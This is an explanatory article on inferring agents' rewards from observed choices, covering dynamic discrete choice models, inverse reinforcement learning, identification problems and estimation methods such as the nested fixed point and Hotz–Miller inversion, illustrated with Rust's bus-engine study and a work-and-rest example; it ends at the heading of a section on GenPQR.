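# Inferring preferences from observed choices when the agents' policies must be estimated

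## What does it mean to infer preferences from choices?

Inferring preferences from choices means using what an agent does to estimate a numerical description of what it wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists do this by estimating dynamic discrete choice models, where "discrete" means that the agent picks from a finite list of options. Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning because they infer a goal from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a known goal. Developers of language models do something similar, called reward modelling, using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In all three fields, the observer sees only individual choices and must also estimate the rule that produced them.

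The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A reward function represents these evaluations as numbers, with higher numbers for what the agent likes better. Economists call the same thing utility.

### A maintenance manager and his buses

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he had to decide whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer what Zurcher thought the costs were from his decisions, and the case contains every part of the general problem.

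The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the mileage on the engine since its last replacement. The *action* is what the agent does, here keeping or replacing the engine. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the chance of replacement might be 1 per cent a month at 100,000 miles and 10 per cent at 250,000. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an action is in a state, counting this month only. For Zurcher it consists mostly of costs. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses, while keeping an old one meant running costs that grew with mileage, plus the risk of a breakdown with passengers aboard.

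Judged by a single month, replacement almost always looks like a bad deal. The case for it lies in the cheaper months that follow, so the agent needs some way of weighing later rewards against present ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With a monthly γ of 0.99, a dollar saved a year from now counts for about 89 cents today. The *Q-function* then gives the expected discounted total of present and future reward from taking an action a in a state s:

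Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The reward is r, and the value of a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state on. When an engine is worn, replacing it has a lower r than keeping it, but may well have a higher Q. Zurcher's choices therefore give direct evidence about Q, and r has to be inferred from Q. This setup is a Markov decision process if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

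### What the observer sees

Rust got his states and actions from monthly odometer readings for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 and a diary of every repair. He had no figures for how much goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus stranded its passengers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the general form of such data as a list of triples, each containing a state, an action and the next state, without rewards. Data on workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and pilots flying helicopters fit the same form.

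The observer isn't given the policy either. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. Nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every situation, so the observer has to rely on recordings of real drivers on real entry ramps. Some researchers ask people to compare two options instead of watching them act. According to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, well-chosen comparisons can avoid some of the ambiguity of demonstrations but require more mental effort from the person answering.

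Preferences can be inferred roughly without a formal model. Engines on Zurcher's newer buses cost about a quarter more to replace than those on the 1975 model, yet he replaced them an average of 57,600 miles and 14.6 months sooner. Rust concluded that the running costs of the newer buses presumably rose faster with mileage. This inference assumes that Zurcher weighed costs sensibly, which Rust defended by pointing to Zurcher's more than twenty years of experience and his incentive to keep his job.

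### The assumed link from reward to behaviour

Such a premise, called a *behavioural model*, states which policy an agent with a given reward would follow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every method needs one, and that most use some version of "the agent does what is best for it, with noise".

Without noise, the model assumes exact optimality, meaning that the agent always takes the action with the highest Q. This assumption conflicts with almost any real record. Unless two actions tie, an optimal agent does the same thing every time it is in the same state, so a rule based on mileage alone would have Zurcher replace all engines of one type at about the same mileage. But on the 1975 buses, he replaced one engine at 121,300 miles and another at 387,300. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice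 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term statistical degeneracy for this problem, in which people in the same observed state choose differently and the model cannot account for it.

*Softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann or logit choice, gets round the difficulty by making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

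The sum runs over all actions b open to the agent, and σ sets the amount of noise. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The agent approaches exact optimality as σ shrinks towards zero and random choice as σ grows.

Economists and machine learning researchers explain the noise differently. Economists assume that the agent chooses optimally but knows things the observer does not. Zurcher, for example, may have heard a knock in the engine. If these unseen influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula follows exactly. Machine learning researchers usually add a bonus for randomness to the agent's goal, which, as Gleave and Toyer explain, lets the method treat poor actions as random mistakes. Kang proves that both explanations lead to the same Q-function and the same policy when their noise scales match, so no record of states and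 actions, however long, can then tell them apart. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour in unchanged circumstances. It matters a good deal for judging whether an odd choice served the agent well, because the economists' explanation implies that it did, while the machine learning explanation treats it as a mistake.

A finer distinction is whether the Q in the formula accounts for noise in the agent's own future choices. Skalse and Abate treat the two versions as separate behavioural models. When the agent takes only one step, the two versions are the same because there are no future choices.

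### Tea, coffee and three ways to go wrong

Suppose that someone chooses between tea and coffee on 100 mornings and takes tea on 70 of them. Nothing follows from the choice except the drink, so Q is simply the reward. With σ set to 1, dividing the softmax probability of tea by that of coffee gives

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(r_tea − r_coffee)

and taking logarithms gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of tea. This small calculation already has the full structure of the inference: count choices, estimate a policy, then turn the policy into a reward by way of the behavioural model. It can fail in three distinct ways.

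*Estimation error* is the gap between the estimated policy and the true one. A hundred mornings give only a rough estimate of how often this person takes tea in the long run. The usual 95 per cent interval around 70 per cent runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. Under the same formula, those limits give reward gaps of roughly 0.45 and 1.32, a nearly threefold difference. With 7,000 teas in 10,000 mornings, the range would narrow to about 0.80 to 0.89. In larger problems the estimated policy often comes from a neural network, and the learner's own imperfections add to the error from limited data.

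*Misspecification* means that the behavioural model does not describe how the agent really chooses. Suppose the coffee had run out on 40 of the 100 mornings. The person had to take tea on those 40 and chose each drink on 30 of the other 60, so the total is still 70 teas and 30 coffees. The true reward gap is zero, and the estimate of 0.85 comes entirely from the false assumption that both drinks were always available. Seeing more mornings like these would make the observer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

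*Partial identification* means that several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. Suppose the softmax model is correct and the 70 per cent is exact. Rewards of 0.85 for tea and 0 for coffee produce this policy, and so do rewards of 10.85 and 10, because only the difference enters the formula. If σ is unknown, the difference is not determined either, because a gap of 1.69 with twice the noise gives the same 70 per cent. Observers deal with this by convention, for instance by fixing coffee at zero as an *anchor*, a reward set in advance. The point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward goes back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). When choices are made over time, rewards can also differ by *shaping*, which moves value between time steps without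 changing the policy.

Rust met all three problems in Madison. The 104 buses he used for estimation had only 60 engine replacements among them, which leaves room for sampling error. His model took each bus's mileage as given, although the company had been moving older buses to charter work and quieter routes. Driving a bus less is one way to spare its engine, and Rust conceded that a plain choice between keeping and replacing was "not strictly correct". He also wrote the cost of keeping an engine as ordinary running costs plus the probability of a breakdown times the cost of one. Without records of running costs or breakdowns, he could not separate these parts, since different combinations give the same total. More years of the same diary would have reduced the sampling error but not the other two problems. Breakdown records would have helped to separate the cost components, and accounting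 for the charter work would have required a richer model of what Zurcher was deciding.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, which would remove mental states from economics. This was the beginning of what economists call revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach was very influential, but most economists continued to treat preferences as evaluations that lie behind choices. Inferring preferences from choices depends on this view, because if a preference were only a pattern of choice, there would be little left to infer once the policy was known, and no behavioural model that could be wrong.

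Work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single decisions, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences. Rust took that step in econometrics in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choice to decisions with later consequences. Operations researchers had long computed the best replacement schedule from known costs, and Rust described his own task in a footnote as the "inverse" problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, found that it was large, and offered rules of thumb for choosing from it. One of their three algorithms covers what they regarded as the more realistic case,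 in which the observer knows the policy only through a finite set of recorded trajectories.

Economists and machine-learning researchers studied this problem separately for years. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a principle of maximum entropy to derive a softmax model for machine learning that was nearly the same as the one economists had been using since Rust's work. Rawat and Rust compared the two literatures in a survey published in August 2026 and found the same equations and the same identification problem in both. The fields still differ mostly in purpose. Economists want to predict the effects of a change in the environment or in government policy, while machine-learning researchers want to train agents from expert demonstrations.

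### Why not simply copy the policy?

An observer who can estimate a policy could stop there, without inferring preferences. *Behaviour cloning* does this by training a model to predict actions from states, without assuming that the actions are good ones. This may be enough to reproduce behaviour in familiar conditions. Skalse and Abate add that if the aim is only to imitate, an inferred reward need not match the agent's real preferences as long as it helps with imitation. The reward does need to match them when the aim is to learn what a person wants.

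Estimating the reward as well as the policy is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the price of a rebuilt engine doubles. A copy of Zurcher's policy would keep replacing engines at the old mileages, because the price is not one of its inputs. With an estimate of his reward, the observer can put in the new price and solve the decision problem again to get a new policy. Rust used his estimates in this way to derive a demand curve for engine replacement. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same and at most needs extending to new states.

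Denmark's tax on new cars is an example on a national scale. It has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data contain hardly any direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), as described by Rawat and Rust, inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Other applications use the inferred reward to choose actions. A project at Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and, according to the survey, improved the overall quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

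A robotics experiment gives a more direct comparison with copying. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rewards that would still work after the environment changed. Rawat and Rust report that in one test, where a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs, a robot trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on the inferred reward developed a new crawling gait. There is also some evidence from people. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

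Many rewards fit the same policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out that the reward a method selects may lead to behaviour under new conditions that the agent's true reward would not. Rawat and Rust imagine a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city traffic and fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves. The car may do well in town and badly on country roads, where a copied policy could fail in much the same way.

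## What would a perfectly known policy reveal about the reward?

Cao and colleagues note that if an agent keeps returning to every state, the share of times it takes each action there converges to the true probability. In that limit, an observer knows the policy exactly. If the observer also knows the probability that each action leads to each next state, no estimation error remains. Any doubt about the reward then comes from partial identification, provided the behavioural model is right.

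A small example shows how much doubt remains. A person wakes up each morning either fresh or tired, then works or rests. Resting leads to a fresh morning the next day, and working leads to a tired one. The person works with probability 0.8 when fresh and 0.3 when tired, and has a daily discount factor of 0.9. The observer wants to know how much this person likes working in each state.

### If the agent always takes the best action

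An exactly optimal agent randomizes only between equally good actions, so we use the closest deterministic policy, which is to work whenever fresh and rest whenever tired.

Ng and Russell's condition for such a policy to be optimal, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, covers rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that takes some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every a and in every state,

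(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under any other action.

Setting every reward to zero turns the condition into 0 ≥ 0, so the all-zero reward always satisfies it. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal as well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that any constant reward has the same defect. Many nontrivial rewards also satisfy the condition. Because the inequalities are linear, doubling one solution or adding two gives another.

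When the reward may also depend on the action, the compatible rewards have an explicit form, which *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives for problems with a fixed end and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives for problems without one:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

V can assign any number to each state. The penalty is zero for actions the agent takes and can be any non-negative number for actions it never takes. Even a perfectly known policy therefore doesn't reveal the values of the states or how bad the rejected actions are.

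An anchor fixes only the values. Suppose that resting has reward 0 in both states, and write f and t for the rewards of working when fresh and when tired. Someone who alternates work and rest earns f every second day, so a fresh morning is worth f/0.19 and a tired one 0.9 times as much. Working when fresh is optimal if f is at least zero, and resting when tired is optimal if t is at most about 0.47 × f. Both conditions hold for f = 1 and t = −50, for f = 100 and t = 40, and for f = t = 0.

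According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell's rules of thumb for choosing a reward from the set favour rewards that are small, mostly zero, and put the best action far ahead of the next best. These rules give a definite answer, but they reflect the analyst's taste and add no information about the agent. Observing less skilled agents can add information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* considers a second agent that pursues the same reward and falls short of the optimum by no more than a known amount. It shows that if, in some state, this agent always takes an action that the expert avoids there, the penalty on that action cannot exceed the known shortfall.

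### From odds to rewards under softmax choice

A softmax agent takes worse actions less often, so the observer can measure the penalties that exactly optimal behavior would leave undetermined. As in the tea and coffee example, we set σ to 1, so that rewards are in units of the noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) does the same and also treats γ as known, since estimating it requires further assumptions or data.

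The inference again starts from the log-odds of one action against another, which now give a difference in Q:

ln[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. In the example, the log-odds of working are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when fresh and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 when tired. The Q of working is therefore 1.39 higher than the Q of resting on a fresh morning, and 0.85 lower on a tired one. In the choice between tea and coffee, this gap was simply the difference in reward. Here it also includes the effect of today's choice on tomorrow.

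The *soft Bellman equation* separates the two. It defines the soft value of a state and uses it to link Q to the reward:

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum in the first line runs over all actions b. In the second line, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In the economists' interpretation, V(s) is the value the agent expects from state s before learning the day's unseen influences. It is higher than the largest Q in that state because the agent can choose its action after learning those influences.

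The first line also shortens the softmax formula to π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state free.

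An anchor in every state supplies the missing numbers. Suppose again that resting has reward 0 whether the person is fresh or tired. Resting leads to a fresh morning, so the formula for resting when fresh reads

0 = ln 0.2 + V(fresh) − 0.9 × V(fresh)

and therefore V(fresh) = 1.609/0.1 = 16.09. The formula for resting when tired reads

0 = ln 0.7 + V(tired) − 0.9 × V(fresh)

which gives V(tired) = 14.48 + 0.36 = 14.84. Working leads to a tired morning, so its rewards are

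r(fresh, work) = ln 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 14.84 = 2.51

r(tired, work) = ln 0.3 + 14.84 − 0.9 × 14.84 = 0.28

Solving the problem forwards with these rewards confirms the result. The Q of working is 15.87 when fresh and 13.64 when tired, while the Q of resting is 14.48 in both states. The Q of working minus the Q of resting is therefore 1.39 when fresh and −0.85 when tired, which matches the gaps implied by the odds.

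The person usually rests on tired mornings, even though the inferred reward for working is slightly higher than the reward for resting. This is because a fresh morning is worth 1.25 more than a tired one, or 1.13 after discounting, and working gives this up. An observer who treated the odds as a direct measure of liking would conclude that the person dislikes working when tired.

The soft values are large compared with the rewards because they include the benefit of making a new choice each day. If all four rewards were zero, each state would still have a soft value of ln 2/0.1, or about 6.9.

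Even with the same policy and anchor, the rewards depend on which version of softmax choice the observer assumes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) sets out the compatible rewards for several behavioural models. For an agent whose Q ignores the noise in its own future choices, the observer replaces ln π(a | s) with the logarithm of the ratio of π(a | s) to the probability of the most likely action in that state. In the example, this changes the rewards for working from 2.51 and 0.28 to 2.63 and 0.40. Exact optimality, soft optimality and this variant all leave the values of the states free, and differ only in what they imply about the gaps in value between actions.

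### A reward that fits any policy

Since V can be any list of numbers, we can set it to zero everywhere. The formula then reduces to r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), so the logarithm of the policy is itself a compatible reward. This holds for every policy with *full support*, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability in every state.

Take ln π(a | s) as the reward and suppose that every state has soft value zero. The future then adds nothing, and Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s). The soft value of each state is

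V(s) = ln Σ exp(ln π(b | s)) = ln Σ π(b | s) = ln 1 = 0

which agrees with the supposition. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so this is the right one. The softmax formula then gives exp(ln π(a | s)) = π(a | s), which is the policy the observer started with.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this result to recover rewards, while Rawat and Rust use it as a warning. The reward ln π contains no information beyond the policy. An agent with this reward would be indifferent between waking up fresh and tired, because both states have value zero. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

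All other solutions follow by shaping. Choose any number c(s) for each state and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′)

The change adds c(s) to the reward in the current state and subtracts the discounted value of c in the next state. Over the agent's lifetime, these terms cancel except for the first, c(s) in the starting state, which no action can alter. The Q-values of all actions in a state therefore change by the same amount, and the policy stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this kind of shaping in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best policy.

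Conversely, as van der Laan and colleagues state, any two rewards that produce the same softmax policy differ by a shaping term. If we write the formula for r(s, a) for both rewards and subtract one from the other, the ln π terms cancel, leaving a shaping term in which c is the difference between the two sets of soft values.

The following table gives three of the infinitely many rewards that produce the example policy.

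| State and action | ln π as reward | Resting always worth 0 | Resting worth 3 when tired, 0 when fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, rest | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh, work | −0.22 | 2.51 | −0.19 |
| Tired, rest | −0.36 | 0 | 3 |
| Tired, work | −1.20 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The middle column describes someone who enjoys working, especially when fresh. The last column describes someone who mildly dislikes working when fresh but does it for the pleasure of resting afterwards. Both people work on 80 per cent of fresh mornings and 30 per cent of tired ones.

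A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence that the inferred reward is right. It isn't evidence for softmax choice either, because every policy that gives each action some probability has a compatible reward, even the policy of a person who decides by rolling dice. A good fit is informative only if the observer has ruled out some rewards in advance, so that the model could have failed to fit.

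### Where anchors come from

The choice between the last two columns depends entirely on the anchor. An observer who assumes that resting is always worth 0, when it is worth 3 on tired mornings, infers the wrong sign for the reward of working when fresh. More data on the same behaviour cannot reveal the mistake, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

Some anchors are easier to justify than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of online serial fiction readers, who can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving to zero and assume that nothing of value follows on the platform, which is plausible for someone who has closed the app. Setting the reward for resting to zero in every state is harder to defend, because rest may well feel different to a tired person than to a rested one. Setting the reward for doing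 nothing to zero has the same weakness wherever doing nothing has consequences, such as pain for a patient who goes without treatment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the observer to anchor the reward by fixing its average in each state, with any chosen weights on the actions, instead of fixing the reward of a single action. If separate records show how well people fare on average in each state under the observed policy, those averages can replace an assumed zero. In the example, the average reward on tired mornings is 0.08 in the middle column and 2.27 in the last, so even a crude survey asking tired people how they feel about their days could tell the two apart. The survey would have to measure the same thing as the reward, in the same units.

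### What the observer can still conclude

Some questions have the same answer for every compatible reward. The most useful is which of two policies serves the agent better, and by how much, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds c(s) to the value of starting in state s under every policy, so this term cancels when the observer compares policies.

If we start from a fresh morning and count only the rewards in the table, always resting is worth 0 in the middle column, and always working is worth 2.51 + 9 × 0.28, or about 5.04. With ln π as the reward, the two policies are worth −16.09 and −11.06, and the difference is again 5.04. The last column also gives a difference of 5.04. An observer who only wants to rank policies in this setting can therefore use ln π as the reward without the anchor.

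Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust quote, concluded that predictions about how the agent would respond to a change can be sensitive to the anchor, but that important classes of them are not. The example contains both kinds. Suppose someone offers the person a bonus worth 1 for working when tired. If we add this bonus to every compatible reward, the rewards still differ only by shaping, so all of them imply that the probability of working rises from 0.30 to 0.61 on tired mornings and from 0.80 to 0.84 on fresh ones. The observer must know what the bonus is worth in units of the noise, which for a cash payment requires a conversion rate.

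Now suppose the person's reward for working doubles, whatever it was. The size of this change depends on the original reward, so the predictions differ. With the rewards in the middle column, the probability of working when tired falls from 0.30 to 0.14, because fresh mornings are now more valuable and resting leads to them. With the rewards in the last column, it rises to 0.50. Predictions can also differ when the transition probabilities change, because the shaping term depends on the old ones.

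### Observations that narrow the set

The ambiguity arises because Q combines today's reward with the value of tomorrow's state. Observations that separate the two will reduce it.

A deadline can do this. Suppose that the person's routine ends on a known date and that nothing afterwards depends on how they finish. On the last day, the odds of working depend only on that day's rewards. With the rewards in the middle column, the person would work with probability 0.93 if fresh and 0.57 if tired. With those in the last column, the probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.08 respectively. Behaviour on the previous day then shows how much the person values starting the last day fresh. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, prove that such data can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same every day, the observer knows the final payoff, and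 the available actions can spread the agent's time over the states in enough different ways.

Restricting the form of the reward also helps. Fu, Luo and Levine, for instance, assume in their adversarial method that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which a policy is compatible with this assumption, and the policy in the example does not meet it. Working leads to a tired morning from either state, and resting leads to a fresh one. If the reward depended only on the state, the person would have the same reason to work on both kinds of morning and would do so equally often, but the probabilities of working are 0.8 and 0.3. The restriction can therefore be tested against a policy, which is an advantage over an anchor on resting, since no policy of this kind could contradict that anchor.

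The most general remedy is to watch the agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities, or discount the future differently, their two policies determine the reward except for a constant that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Suppose that the person in the example goes through a more impatient period with a discount factor of 0.5, and that the observer now finds probabilities of working of 0.857 when fresh and 0.391 when tired. Let d be the amount by which a fresh morning is worth more than a tired one under the old discount factor, and e the same amount under the new one. Resting leads to a fresh morning from either state. The change in how often the person rests when fresh, relative to when tired, therefore gives one equation, and the change in the odds of working gives another:

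e − d = 0.20

0.9d − 0.5e = 0.40

The solution is d = 1.25 and e = 1.45. Substituting d into the reward formula shows that the reward for working exceeds the reward for resting by 2.51 when the person is fresh and by 0.28 when the person is tired. It also shows that resting is worth the same in both states, which the observer previously had to assume. The observer can now rule out the last column of the table, because it implies that an impatient person would work with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20.

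*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when changing only the discount factor is enough to identify the reward. Observing agents in several environments helps less when the agents are exactly optimal. Cao and colleagues report that earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in which the observer chooses the environments, recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor. The scale remains unknown because exactly optimal agents make no mistakes from which to judge the size of the differences in value between actions.

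All of this assumes that both policies are known exactly. Solving the two equations for d means dividing by 0.4, the difference between the discount factors. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the observer would divide by 0.01, and a small error in either policy would cause an error in d about forty times as large. Cao and colleagues note more generally that two environments may differ enough to determine the reward in theory and still be too similar to determine it from an estimated policy.

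## How can a reward be recovered from an estimated policy?

An observer with real data has counts instead of probabilities. Suppose that over 150 days, the person who chooses each morning between work and rest works on 54 of 70 fresh mornings and 26 of 80 tired ones. The observer estimates the probabilities of working as 77.1 and 32.5 per cent, when the true ones are 80 and 30. The observer can put these estimates into the reward formula as if they were exact, again with resting worth 0. The estimated rewards for working are then 2.19 when fresh and 0.24 when tired, whereas the true policy gives 2.51 and 0.28.

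The two-stage approach estimates the policy, then treats the estimate as the true policy and inverts it to recover the reward. The alternative is to search over rewards directly and derive the policy each one implies, as Rust did in his study of bus engine replacement in Madison.

### Zurcher's engines and the nested fixed point

In the simplest version of Rust's model, running costs rise in proportion to mileage. The observer then has to estimate only two numbers, the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise, both in units of the noise in Zurcher's choices.

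Sixty replacements are too few to estimate the policy well by counting choices at each mileage. If the observer divides the mileage scale into 90 bands, at least 30 contain no replacements. The estimated probability of replacement in those bands is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the reward formula fails.

Rust's *nested fixed point* method starts from a guess at the two costs instead of estimating the policy band by band. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those costs, which gives a Q-function and, from it, a probability of replacement at every mileage. An outer loop then computes the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the choices Zurcher made. It moves the guess towards costs with a higher likelihood and runs the inner loop again. The "fixed point" is the Q-function that the Bellman equation leaves unchanged.

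The resulting policy is always one that some pair of costs would produce, so Zurcher's choices at one mileage help to estimate his choice probabilities at all the others. This makes good use of the 60 replacements, provided that running costs rise as assumed.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. The simplest inner loop puts a guess at Q into the right-hand side of the equation, computes the left-hand side and repeats. Each round is guaranteed to shrink the error only by a factor of γ. With a monthly γ of 0.99, a thousandfold reduction can take almost 690 rounds, and the outer loop needs a new solution for every pair of costs it tries. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but as Rawat and Rust explain, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. This is easy when mileage is the only variable and takes 100 values, but four such variables produce 100 million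 states.

In 2012, Su and Judd proposed removing the inner loop by treating the Q-function as a set of additional unknowns constrained by the Bellman equation. They reported that this was much faster. Rawat and Rust attribute the speedup to the slow inner loop of the nested method used in the comparison, and say that the two methods take about the same time when the nested method uses Newton's method. Both methods require the transition probabilities. Rust could estimate these from odometer readings, but Kang points out that estimating them becomes much harder when the state has many dimensions.

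### Hotz and Miller: solve once, then fit

Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated solutions in 1993 by estimating the policy first. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable properties of a state and action:

r(s, a) = θ₁x₁(s, a) + θ₂x₂(s, a) + …

For Zurcher, one feature could be 1 when he replaces the engine and 0 otherwise, and another could be the mileage of the engine in use. The weights θ would then be the negatives of the two costs.

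The agent's long-run value depends on how much of each feature it will accumulate. Once the observer has an estimated policy π̂, those totals no longer depend on the unknown weights. For each feature, the observer solves

R(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π̂(b | s′) R(s′, b)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over the actions b available there. R(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the feature if the agent takes action a now and follows π̂ afterwards. In Madison, it would give the discounted number of future replacements and the discounted total of future mileage readings.

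The value of the future also includes the unseen influences on choice. An agent that knows these influences takes an action when they favour it, and a rarely chosen action must have had an unusually strong push. Under the Gumbel assumption, with σ set to 1, the average push behind a chosen action is −ln π(a | s). For a person who rests on only 20 per cent of fresh mornings, this is 1.61 on the mornings when they do rest. The *correction term* E adds up these amounts over the future:

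E(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π̂(b | s′) [E(s′, b) − ln π̂(b | s′)]

The Q-function is then the weighted sum of the R's plus E, and the observer puts it into the softmax formula:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(θ₁R₁(s, a) + θ₂R₂(s, a) + … + E(s, a))

This is a logit model, a standard statistical model for choices, with the R's as explanatory variables. With K features, the observer solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once and then finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. With the nested method, the observer would have to solve a nonlinear problem for every set of weights tried.

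The work-and-rest example shows what the feature totals do. Let one feature count work on fresh mornings and the other count work on tired mornings, and use the true policy. Working on a fresh morning adds 1 to the first total immediately. But it also makes the next morning a tired one, which lowers the discounted amount of later work on fresh mornings by 0.50. The net gain in the first total is therefore 0.50, and the second total rises by 0.19. The correction term differs by 0.07 between working and resting. Setting the differences in Q equal to the log-odds gives one equation for fresh mornings and one for tired ones:

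1.39 = 0.50θ₁ + 0.19θ₂ + 0.07

−0.85 = −0.50θ₁ + 1.19θ₂ + 0.07

Before rounding, the solution is θ₁ = 2.51 and θ₂ = 0.28, the same rewards as before. The fit is exact here because there are as many weights as log-odds. Zurcher's problem has only two weights for many mileages, so the logit gives the best approximate fit.

Noise in π̂ enters the R's and E, so the shortcut estimates the weights less precisely than the nested method does. Later versions reduce this loss of precision by repeating the two stages or by adding a correction.

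Hotz and three colleagues replaced the linear equations with simulation in 1994. Their method draws many possible futures from the estimated policy and transition probabilities and averages the totals. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, Khwaja and Srivastava (2026) observe that this method uses each simulated path only to value its starting point, although the path passes through many other states and actions. Their version updates the value of every state and action along the path, using the latest estimate of the next one's value instead of waiting for the path to end. They tested it on simulated data from an engine-replacement model and a model of food purchases. Using paths up to ten times shorter, it was up to several thousand times more accurate than the 1994 method, and 6 to 14 times faster on a problem with about 5.77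 million states.

### GenPQR: a classifier and repeated regressions

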